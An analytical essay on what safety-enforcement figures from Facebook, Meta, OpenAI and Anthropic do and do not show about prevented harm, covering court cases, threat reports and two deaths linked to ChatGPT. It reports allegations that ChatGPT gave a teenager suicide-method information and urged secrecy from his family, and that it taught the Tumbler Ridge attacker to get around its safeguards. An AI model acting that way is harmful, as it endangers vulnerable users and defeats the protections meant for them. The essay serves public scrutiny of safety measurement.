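Taken literally, Zuckerberg's statement means that Facebook left up the other 6% of the hate speech it found. More likely, the 94% was the proactive rate, and the other 6% were posts that Facebook removed after a user reported them. Either way, the figure leaves out hate speech that Facebook never noticed.

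The 5% is harder to calculate because it requires estimating how much hate speech the company missed. It also matters whether it refers to hateful posts or to views of them, since a few viral posts can account for much of the audience.

### Whether the statement misled Congress

Haugen's complaints refer to Zuckerberg's public statements at least 20 times, and the Post concluded that the statements often conflicted with the company's internal findings. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, dismissed the criticism as "based on selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context".

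The 94% figure is misleading but not necessarily false, since it doesn't contradict the leaked internal estimate. A member of Congress who wants to know how much hate speech is left on Facebook would probably hear "94%" and conclude that most of it is gone, but if the internal estimate was about right, most of it was still there.

Lever has a point about context, since a removal rate leaves out anything Facebook did to limit a post's audience without deleting it. The 94% figure needed at least as much context, and Facebook was in the best position to supply it. Showing that Zuckerberg deliberately misled Congress would also require evidence that he knew of the low estimates when he testified, which the Post's summary doesn't provide.

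### Facebook's case for prevalence

Facebook replied that critics should look at prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, instead of removals. This is a good argument, because a hateful post that nobody sees does little damage and doesn't count towards prevalence. If Facebook ranks a hateful post lower in people's feeds, prevalence falls even though the removal count stays the same. Prevalence also covers posts that Facebook's systems missed, because the company estimates it by labelling a sample of views.

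Prevalence can be low even if a platform removes very little. Suppose 7 of every 10,000 views on a platform are of hateful posts, a prevalence of 0.07%, and the platform removes 4% of hateful posts before anyone sees them. If the removed posts would have been as popular as the rest, prevalence without the removals would have been 0.07/0.96, or about 0.073%. Prevalence is low mainly because hateful posts would have made up a tiny share of views anyway.

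Prevalence measures only the harm that remains with the safeguard in place, so it can be low whether the safeguard is very good or nearly useless.

Prevalence also depends on the company's rules. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views are of forbidden posts, and the company then allows a kind of post that accounts for four of those views. Prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.06%, although users see the same posts as before. If the newly permitted posts then become three times as common, prevalence barely changes.

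A low worldwide average can also hide a much higher prevalence among some groups of users. The Post reported that a test account in India was flooded with violent anti-Muslim propaganda. According to one internal summary from 2020, 84% of Facebook's efforts against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world.

### What the 2019 advisory group endorsed

In 2019, two years before the leak, a group of outside experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, judged prevalence and Facebook's other published measures reasonable. The group compared prevalence with the way police forces measure crime. But it pointed out that, besides the number of victims, the police also want to know how many crimes came to their attention, how many may have escaped it and how many people committed them.

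The experts could vouch for the design of Facebook's measurements but not for the results, because they did not audit the underlying data. Facebook gave them confidential details of its methods and access to the engineers who produced the figures, but no user data. They found that Facebook's method of checking its own accuracy was well designed "if executed as described", in Facebook's words.

The group also made 15 recommendations, of which these bear most directly on how much hate speech Facebook missed and how much harm it did.

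| What the group asked Facebook to do | Facebook's reply in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Publish accuracy rates | It was looking for a measure that could cope with ambiguous posts |
| Publish rates of appeal and reversal | It agreed to publish how much content users appealed and how much it restored |
| Check moderators' judgements against users' understanding of the rules | It declined, because users often don't know the rules |
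| Report prevalence as a share of posts as well as views | It called this interesting but not a priority |
| Report removals and other actions as a share of all estimated violations | This depended on the previous measure, but it would look for ways to explain how the existing figures relate |
| Report prevalence for separate groups of users | Its sampling method might not allow this |
| Give serious violations more weight | Its researchers were working on this, but severity is hard to measure |
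| Relate prevalence to real-world harm | It did not think the enforcement report could do this |
| Account for changes in the rules | It agreed and was considering how |

The fifth request in the table is for the figure that leaked in 2021, an estimate of the share of violations Facebook acted on. If Facebook had published it, people could have seen without Haugen's documents that a proactive rate of 94% could coexist with a removal rate of 5%.

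Facebook did have a technical reason for not publishing it. The company samples views, so to estimate the number of forbidden *posts* it would have to weight each post in the sample by how rarely people see it:

*Estimated forbidden posts* = the sum, over the forbidden posts in the sample, of total views ÷ (sample size × views of that post)

Suppose a platform samples 10,000 of its billion views to estimate how many forbidden posts it has. Each sampled view represents 100,000 views, so a forbidden post in the sample adds one post to the estimate if it has 100,000 views, but 10,000 posts if it has only 10. A single obscure post can therefore change the estimate greatly, and a post with no views can never be sampled. Facebook would also have to sample continuously or miss posts that it removed quickly. The company and the group agreed that a reliable count would require a separate measurement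 effort.

This justifies some caution about the leaked estimates, which may have been equally rough, but it doesn't fully justify publishing nothing. Facebook's researchers evidently thought a rough estimate was useful, and the company could have published a wide range with an explanation.

Facebook's reply about user reports is also only partly convincing. Facebook said it could act on very few of them because some lacked context, some came from users who misunderstood the rules, and some were part of abusive campaigns. Those are good reasons not to let users decide which posts to remove. But if users regularly report upsetting posts that the rules allow, prevalence doesn't measure something those users care about.

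Facebook added the amounts of appealed and restored content to its report in 2019. It was slower to publish figures on accuracy. In 2025 the company, now called Meta, estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large-scale spam. That implies an overall precision of 80–90%, though Meta gave no breakdown by type of violation. Meta promised to add regular figures on its mistakes later in 2025, but Davy wrote in January 2026 that it had still not published the precision and recall that the group wanted.

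### Stable prevalence under looser rules

In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules to allow more speech, including on immigration and gender. It also began to rely more on user reports for less serious violations and required more confidence before removing a post. In May it said it had halved its mistakes in the United States while prevalence had "remained largely unchanged for most problem areas".

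If this is right, Meta's users lost fewer legitimate posts without seeing much more harmful content. The comparison is open to dispute, though, because Meta changed its rules between the two measurements. Content that broke the rules in December but was allowed in February counts towards prevalence only in the first period. Prevalence could therefore stay level while people saw more of the content that Meta used to forbid.

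Meta acknowledged two exceptions, both on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Meta called both increases small, which is true in absolute terms. The rise in violent and graphic content amounts to two or three more views in every 10,000, but that is a relative increase of between 29% and 50% in about one quarter.

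Meta took action on less content in a range of policy areas, and its proactive rate fell. Fewer mistaken removals can explain only part of a large drop in removals. If 10–20% of removals were wrong and Meta halved the errors without changing anything else, removals would fall by only 5–10%. A larger fall would suggest that Meta was also leaving up posts it would previously have removed correctly.

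Prevalence may have stayed fairly level because the posts that Meta stopped removing had few viewers, in which case removing them had never prevented much exposure. Or many of those posts may have had plenty of viewers but no longer counted as violations. Meta could find out which by asking reviewers to judge the same sample of views under the old and new rules. The advisory group's request that Meta account for rule changes was meant for situations like this.

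### New Mexico's child safety case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the company had deceived the public about how safe its platforms were for children. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the penalty at $375 million. The trial gave outsiders another chance to compare the company's public statements with its internal research.

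According to Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children in 1st wave*, the jury had to decide whether specific statements about safety from Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's head of safety Antigone Davis misled users. It also considered a list of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including problems enforcing its ban on users under 13 and the prevalence of content about teenage suicide.

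After a second phase of the trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he found that Meta's enforcement reports and their prevalence figures were "insufficient" to inform the public about the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations. He did not find that the prevalence figures were false, and he did not name the enforcement reports as one of the misrepresentations.

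One reason was that few people would find the reports. Meta's home page did not link directly to the section of the site that holds them, and app users had to go through several menus. New users did not see a link when they signed up.

The judge also relied on Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, who testified that the reports assess "Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems" instead of how common the problems are. This description fits the count of actions and the proactive rate, but it fits prevalence less well, because prevalence includes violations that Meta's systems missed. Lubin concluded that teenagers can't learn from the reports how often users encounter problems such as suicide content or sexual exploitation, which seems right for prevalence too. According to an internal presentation from 2023, "[t]eens have worse integrity experiences than adults", and an average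 over all users would hide that difference.

Other internal documents described harms that prevalence is not designed to measure. In a 2019 test, Meta found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to the "People You May Know" feature. A teenager's holiday photo breaks no rule, so it doesn't count toward prevalence, even if Instagram's algorithm shows it to a man looking for children to abuse.

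Meta said that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first quarter of 2025. At the trial, Jonathan Talley, who commands the New Mexico unit that investigates such crimes, testified that most of the reports his unit received from Meta were "junk tips". About 75% of Meta's reports for New Mexico required a warrant before the police could open them, because nobody at Meta had looked at the contents. Talley was describing only one state, and a report that nobody at Meta reviewed can still be useful. Still, his testimony suggests that some of the 1.7 million reports took police time without protecting a child.

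### What the court ordered

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health, bringing the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta must also regularly show users in New Mexico a banner linking to its safety information and enforcement reports, and a person must review reports of new child abuse material from the state before Meta sends them on.

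The order requires Meta to report its "rates of detection" of new child abuse material and improve them by at least 5% over five years, but it doesn't define the rate. If the rate is the share of all such material that Meta finds, Meta will first have to estimate how much it misses. If it is the number of items detected, Meta could meet the target because more people were posting abuse material. It is also unclear whether a 5% improvement on a rate of 60% means 63% or 65%.

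At trial, Meta's lawyers argued that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, and acknowledged that some gets through. They also argued that investing in safety is good for business. After the verdict, a spokesperson said Meta disagreed and would appeal, as reported in The Journal's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*. Under the August order, the five years of obligations will pause during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

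### A second verdict and a claim of 99%

A separate New Mexico lawsuit, filed in 2021, mostly concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that harvested data from millions of Facebook users. It also covered Facebook's statements about hate speech and misinformation. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 the jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading.

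News reports differ on what the jury decided about harmful content. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury found wilful violations in all five categories it considered, including hate speech and misinformation. *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the state failed to prove that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content. Both can be right if the three statements that the jury did not find misleading were about removals, and the statements about hate speech that it did find misleading were about something else. None of these accounts identifies the 94% as one of the 29 statements, so we can't tell from the verdict whether that figure misled anyone.

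Defending Facebook, its lawyer Dane Butswinkas gave the jury a similar figure, saying that the platform protects users from 99% of content that violates its standards, according to Schuettler's *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico as trial over privacy*. If this was a proactive rate, it leaves out everything Facebook missed. If it meant that at least 99% of views are of permitted content, it is probably true, but it would also be nearly true of a platform with very weak moderation. If it meant that Facebook removes 99% of all violations, it would be a remarkable improvement on the internal estimates of a few years earlier and would need strong evidence.

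The two juries also counted violations differently. In the child safety case, the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who used Meta's platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. That count is counterfactual, and the jury put it at 75,000. In the second case, the jury multiplied each misleading statement by its potential audience in the state, which has about two million people, and arrived at 43,899,720 violations.

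The second method has much the same weakness as a count of warnings shown, because it doesn't establish that anyone saw a statement or acted on it. Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, thinks the judgment's most vulnerable point is the lack of proof that any particular person saw or relied on the statements. Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal, which New Mexico's attorney general has said could take two to three years.

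## What AI companies' enforcement figures count

Facebook's researchers estimated how much hate speech the company was missing, though outsiders learned of this only through a leak. AI companies publish few such estimates for violence, fraud or propaganda. They mostly publish totals of their enforcement actions and accounts of cases they consider important.

| Figure | Stage it counts | Evidence of outcomes given with it |
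|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's police referrals: over 200, July–September 2026 | Cases sent to the authorities | Two news stories |
| OpenAI's threat reports: a handful of operations each | Bans, and occasionally refusals | Views, press coverage and the operators' own records, mostly from before the ban |
| Anthropic's bans: 1.45 million accounts, July–December 2025 | Bans | Appeals and overturned bans, which concern mistakes, not harm |
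| OpenAI's child safety reports: 126,597, January–June 2026 | Reports sent | None |

None of these figures comes with an estimate of the total number of attempts, so a reader can't tell what share of the problem it represents.

### Over 200 police referrals

OpenAI announced its referral figure on 30 October 2026 in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Rijo reports that OpenAI also said the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". The figure counts messages that OpenAI sent, but the quoted statement is a claim about prevention, which OpenAI supports with links to two news stories.

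Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo of spending two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter if, for instance, they showed that he was writing fiction.

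This is much better evidence than a log entry, because people outside OpenAI judged the threat serious enough to act on, and the boy may be alive because they did. But as with defendants held before trial, nobody can observe what the man would have done if the police had left him alone. He also can't be one of the 200. Fifty-four days before 13 August is 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter began.

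The other story, from the Florida television station WPBF, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. Cyberstalking can be frightening and dangerous without involving a violent plot. Even two perfect examples would reveal little about the other referrals, since OpenAI presumably picked cases that turned out well.

The number of attacks that the referrals prevented depends on two rates that OpenAI hasn't published:

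*Attacks prevented* = people referred × share who would otherwise have attacked someone × share of those attacks that the referral stops

Suppose 5% of the 200 people referred in a quarter would have attacked someone, and the referrals stop half of those attacks. Then OpenAI has prevented five attacks that quarter, which would be impressive. If only 0.5% would have attacked someone, it has prevented one attack every six months. That might still be worthwhile, since one attack can kill many people. But each quarter OpenAI would also have referred 190 people to the police in the first case, and 199 in the second, who were not going to attack anybody. The Brazilian case suggests that a referral can put someone in custody for weeks.

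These rates are hard to estimate, but OpenAI left out other things it could easily have counted. Rijo notes that it didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, or how many concerned threats against specific people. It also didn't give the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI may not know about every arrest, because the police don't have to tell it, but it could publish how often they replied and what they said. Some referrals may also have concerned people the police were already investigating. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, so the authorities are sometimes the first to notice.

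A figure for an earlier quarter would be of limited use, because OpenAI decides which users to refer. It set out its criteria in April 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raised the question of when it should alert the police. It said it may refer a user who has not mentioned a target, method or date. If staff apply such flexible criteria more cautiously after a tragedy, they will refer more people even if no more users are planning violence.

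### What the first Community Safety Report could add

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months and plans to publish the first, covering July to December 2026, in early 2027. The report is meant to discuss how effective the safeguards are and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not listed the metrics. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the October post had no counts of banned accounts, paused accounts or chats that ChatGPT had ended.

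A count of ended chats would be easy to misread as a count of people. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) explains that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A user who starts a new chat each time could produce five ended chats before the pause. A total of 5,000 could therefore come from 5,000 people who each stopped after one or from 1,000 who each continued until the pause.

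OpenAI is also making ChatGPT give less detail about past mass attacks, even when users could find the same detail with a search engine. The limit may still help if a would-be attacker finds one clear summary more useful than scattered articles. But it applies whatever the user's reason for asking, so a count of these refusals would include students and journalists.

The new safeguards were due to start rolling out a few weeks after 30 October, so the first report will cover at least four months without them and at most two months with them. To compare the two periods, OpenAI would need to measure something other than the safeguards' own output, because a count of chats ended by a feature that didn't exist in September starts at zero and can only rise.

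### The campaign that went ahead after a refusal

Since early 2024, OpenAI has also published threat reports about scammers, hackers and propagandists who used its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the web page for its February 2026 report, presents the cases as examples of "detecting and preventing malicious uses of AI". The full report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), contains much more evidence of detection than of prevention.

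In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The user's six-part draft plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, stirring up online anger about the cost of living, and accusing Takaichi of leaning to the far right.

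ChatGPT refused, but the user returned at the end of the month and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The report's five topics broadly matched the draft plan, with only Inner Mongolia missing. OpenAI's investigators then found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several websites. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) put the refusal in its headline, although OpenAI had said in its summary that the operation seemed to have gone ahead.

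The refusal blocked a request, but the campaign happened anyway, so this is displacement. Most of the plan went ahead without ChatGPT's advice, which suggests that the operator never needed much help. If ChatGPT would have made the campaign more persuasive, the refusal prevented some harm, but nobody can measure how much from a single case.

The campaign did fail, though apparently for other reasons. By late November none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. According to the user's own status report, social media platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. If that is true, those platforms probably did more to stop the campaign than ChatGPT did.

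OpenAI found out what happened after its chatbot refused to help only because the user came back and asked the chatbot to edit a status report. Few users will do that. If the user had written the report in a word processor, OpenAI's records would have shown a harmful request, a refusal and no further activity, just as they would if the refusal had stopped the user.

OpenAI eventually banned the account, but this probably did little to disrupt the wider effort, which the user called "cyber special operations". The user's reports described 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts, and experiments with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen that the teams could run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but if it is roughly right, the ban took an editing tool away from one member of a large organisation. Publishing the tactics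 may have been more useful, since it can help other companies find related accounts.

One of those tactics is to use other companies' safeguards against the people they are supposed to protect. The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, into arguing with them on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the complaints, but X had restricted Hui Bo's account by late November 2025. If the complaints were the reason, the restriction would appear in X's enforcement figures as action against a rule-breaker, even though the safeguard had harmed him.

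### How much had succeeded before the bans

OpenAI calls each of these cases a "disruption", which nearly always means that it banned accounts. Many of the operations had been running for some time before the bans. The February report describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency and used an AI chatbot to flirt with men in Indonesia. The scammers then talked the men into making larger and larger payments. OpenAI estimated that the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Another group, also probably in Cambodia, pretended to be lawyers who could recover money lost in earlier scams. The FBI and one of the law firms the group impersonated had issued public warnings, so sources outside OpenAI confirm at least some of the harm in that case.

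The estimates of damage are rough. For the dating scam, OpenAI's main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it says clearly that it could not verify it. Its section on impact also mentions only hundreds of "targets" at a time, and a target may never pay anything. (One of its conversions is wrong as well. It gives a demand for 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000, but the sum was worth roughly $1,200.)

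To estimate what the ban prevented, OpenAI would also need to know how long it delayed the scammers. Suppose the dating scam took in $3,000 a day. If the ban stopped it for ten days, it saved victims $30,000, but if the scammers switched to another company's model the same evening, it saved them almost nothing. The delay probably varies between scams. The dating scammers had built an automated chatbot on OpenAI's models, which would take some work to replace. The fake lawyers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, which many other tools can do.

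Switching between AI models seems to be common. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly banning people who appeared to use several models. It also described the return of a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that it had disrupted before. This time the operators used ChatGPT to write prompts for making videos, apparently with other companies' models. OpenAI can report a second disruption when an operation returns, even though the return shows that the first disruption didn't stop it.

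Counting prompts or posts would be no better than counting bans. In the February report, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The audience seems to have mattered far more than the text. The accounts OpenAI banned could no longer write tweets with ChatGPT, but Rybar kept its 1.4 million Telegram subscribers.

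OpenAI compares propaganda operations using the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest) according to how far an operation has spread. OpenAI put Rybar's operation at the top of category 3. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that OpenAI reported its first disruption of a category 5 operation in October 2026. A high rating makes a ban sound more impressive, but it also means the operation had reached more people before the ban. An operation that OpenAI stopped on its first day would get the lowest rating or never appear in a report.

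The category 5 operation was a Russian campaign, aimed mostly at damaging Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators had already used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get round one block. They ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was those employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Losing access may therefore have disrupted their internal reporting more than their propaganda.

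Those reports are also weak evidence of what the campaign achieved, because people writing to their boss about their own propaganda have an incentive to exaggerate its success, as a company does with its safeguards. OpenAI can check some claims by looking for the articles and posts. It did this in the Takaichi case and found that they had almost no audience.

OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, also covers an Iranian campaign that used fake journalists. The campaign had used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real news outlets published, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). OpenAI's ban could stop further articles, but people had already read the published ones. Naming the fake journalists may have done more, because editors can now delete those articles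 and reject new ones.

OpenAI deserves credit for reporting when operations failed, even though this makes its own intervention look less important. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, says that a fake Israel-based think tank seemed to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI also generally separates what an operation did from its impact, and says when it can't verify something. Readers of these reports can often work out that a ban prevented little, which they couldn't do from a total alone.

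### Anthropic's 1.45 million bans

Anthropic's total for the second half of 2025 averages about 7,900 banned accounts a day. Automated systems presumably made most of those decisions. The total doesn't distinguish somebody building malware from somebody who opened a thousand accounts to send spam, so its size is a poor guide to how much danger there was.

Users appealed 52,000 times, or about 3.6 times for every 100 bans, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans. That is about 3.3% of the appeals and 0.12% of the bans. These figures don't show that the other 99.88% of bans were correct. If a tenth of all bans, or 145,000, had been wrong, the published figures could be exactly the same as long as most of the affected users opened a new account or moved to a rival instead of appealing. The appeals that Anthropic decided may also concern bans from before July.

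Even an accurate ban may prevent nothing. A spammer who loses ten accounts and carries on with an eleventh adds ten bans to the total. Anthropic admitted that it didn't know whether the builder of the security camera tools went on to succeed, and it probably doesn't know this about most of the other users it banned either.

### Reports of child abuse material

OpenAI sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Although the two totals are nearly equal, the reports don't each concern a different image, and their number isn't a count of offenders or children. OpenAI said in its report for the first half of 2025 that it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. It reports child endangerment as well as abuse images.

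Blocking a photograph of abuse that somebody uploads to a chatbot can't prevent the abuse it shows, which has already happened. Reporting the upload can still protect a child if it leads the police to the uploader or the victim. The National Center reviews these reports and passes them to the police, so any evidence that they protected a child would come from investigations, not from OpenAI's total.

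The National Center received 1.5 million reports in 2025 that were labelled as linked to generative AI. Of these, 1.1 million, or 73%, came from Amazon, which had scanned data intended for training its AI models. Amazon's reports contained nothing that investigators could act on. Because the total combines different events, it can badly mislead readers who take it as a count of AI-generated abuse images or of people using chatbots to make them.

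The confusion came from one checkbox on the reporting form. A company could tick the "generative AI" box because a user had asked a chatbot to create an abuse image, a user had uploaded an old photograph to a chatbot, or the company had found old photographs in its training data. Only the first involves anyone trying to make new material with AI. Amazon's case involved no chatbot user to investigate.

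Excluding Amazon's reports from the 2025 total of 1.5 million corrects the largest part of the error and leaves about 400,000. Even that isn't a count of AI-generated images, since the same box covers uploads of existing ones. The total also depends heavily on what one company decides to scan. If Amazon had checked the same data a year later, the 2025 total would have been about 400,000 without any change in what offenders did.

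Amazon's scans may still have been worthwhile. If the company removed the images before training, its models would be less likely to learn to produce similar ones. That would be real prevention, but it would depend on how many of the images Amazon removed and what the models could do afterwards. The 1.1 million reports to the National Center measure neither. A separate box for training data on the report form would let the police look first at other reports that might help them find a child.

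## Two cases in which a chatbot company detected danger

Enforcement totals rarely show what happened to the users involved. In two cases involving ChatGPT, the outcome is known because people died. Lawsuits and pressure from the Canadian government then revealed part of what OpenAI had detected before the deaths. In the table below, "alleged" means that one side says it and no court has tested it, "admitted" means that OpenAI has said it about its own conduct, and "established" means that nobody seriously disputes it.

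| Stage | Adam Raine, California | Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm (alleged by his parents) | OpenAI's system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 (admitted) |
| Response | ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times (alleged by OpenAI) but never ended a conversation (alleged by his parents) | Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police (admitted) |
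| Afterwards | He went on using ChatGPT until the day he died (alleged by his parents) | The attacker used a second account (admitted) |
| Harm | He died by suicide on 11 April 2025 (established) | She killed eight people on 10 February 2026 (established) |

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old high school student who began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. The complaint also includes unusually detailed safety telemetry for one user.

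According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. His parents say that OpenAI never stopped a conversation in response to these flags, although ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book.

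More than half of the flagged messages, 196, scored 50% or less, so a stricter threshold would have produced a much smaller total. The number of flags may also have grown only about as fast as Adam's use, which rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, according to the complaint. But the count is more informative than the rate here, because a boy who writes about self-harm 20 times a week is probably in more danger than one who does so twice, however much else either of them writes.

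A large number of detections can also hide the most important miss. According to the complaint, the last image Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. The complaint also cites OpenAI documentation that claims up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. That figure might mean very little, depending on the test. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time on ordinary traffic.

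It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI could have seen these scores while Adam was alive. The complaint says that the system tracked him in real time, but the passage with the counts doesn't explain how the family's lawyers obtained them. Outside developers can run any text through OpenAI's moderation tool. If the lawyers scored the chats after his death, the counts show what the system could detect, and OpenAI's own log from the time may differ.

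OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original lawsuit quoted selected parts of chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

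### What the two counts leave open

Both sides are citing telemetry, and both counts could be accurate. The parents count detections and OpenAI counts warnings. Neither number measures prevention.

More than 100 warnings to one person are mainly a sign that the danger continued. If the first few had led Adam to a helpline or a trusted adult and ended the crisis, ChatGPT probably would not have given him dozens more. Some of the warnings may still have helped him for a night or a week. The total also includes any reply that recommended a helpline and then offered harmful information.

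The two sides are also arguing about different counterfactuals. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what would have happened if he had never used ChatGPT, while the flags are relevant to what would have happened if OpenAI had acted on them, for example by having a person read the chats or by alerting his parents. Even if he was at high risk before he used ChatGPT, someone could still have saved his life by stepping in. OpenAI could therefore be right that ChatGPT didn't cause his death even if a better safeguard would have prevented it, as his parents argue.

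It would be a mistake to assume that ending the conversations would have saved him, though.

A suicidal person whom a chatbot cuts off might call a friend, feel rejected, or open a different chatbot. According to the complaint, ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI instructed it not to "change or quit the conversation". The parents see the change as putting engagement before safety. OpenAI could answer that a flat refusal leaves somebody in crisis alone. Comparing the outcomes of the two policies would help settle the dispute, but neither side's counts allow that comparison.

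The Raine case seems to have no trial date or verdict yet. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues. The judge could decide that question without deciding whether any safeguard would have kept Adam alive.

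### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

OpenAI had noticed her eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". A report on enforcement would have counted this as a success,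 since the system had detected a dangerous person, staff had reviewed the case, and the company had imposed its usual penalty.

OpenAI also had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her second account, which the company found only after her name became public. This is a simple form of displacement, since she didn't need to switch to another chatbot. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its safeguards.

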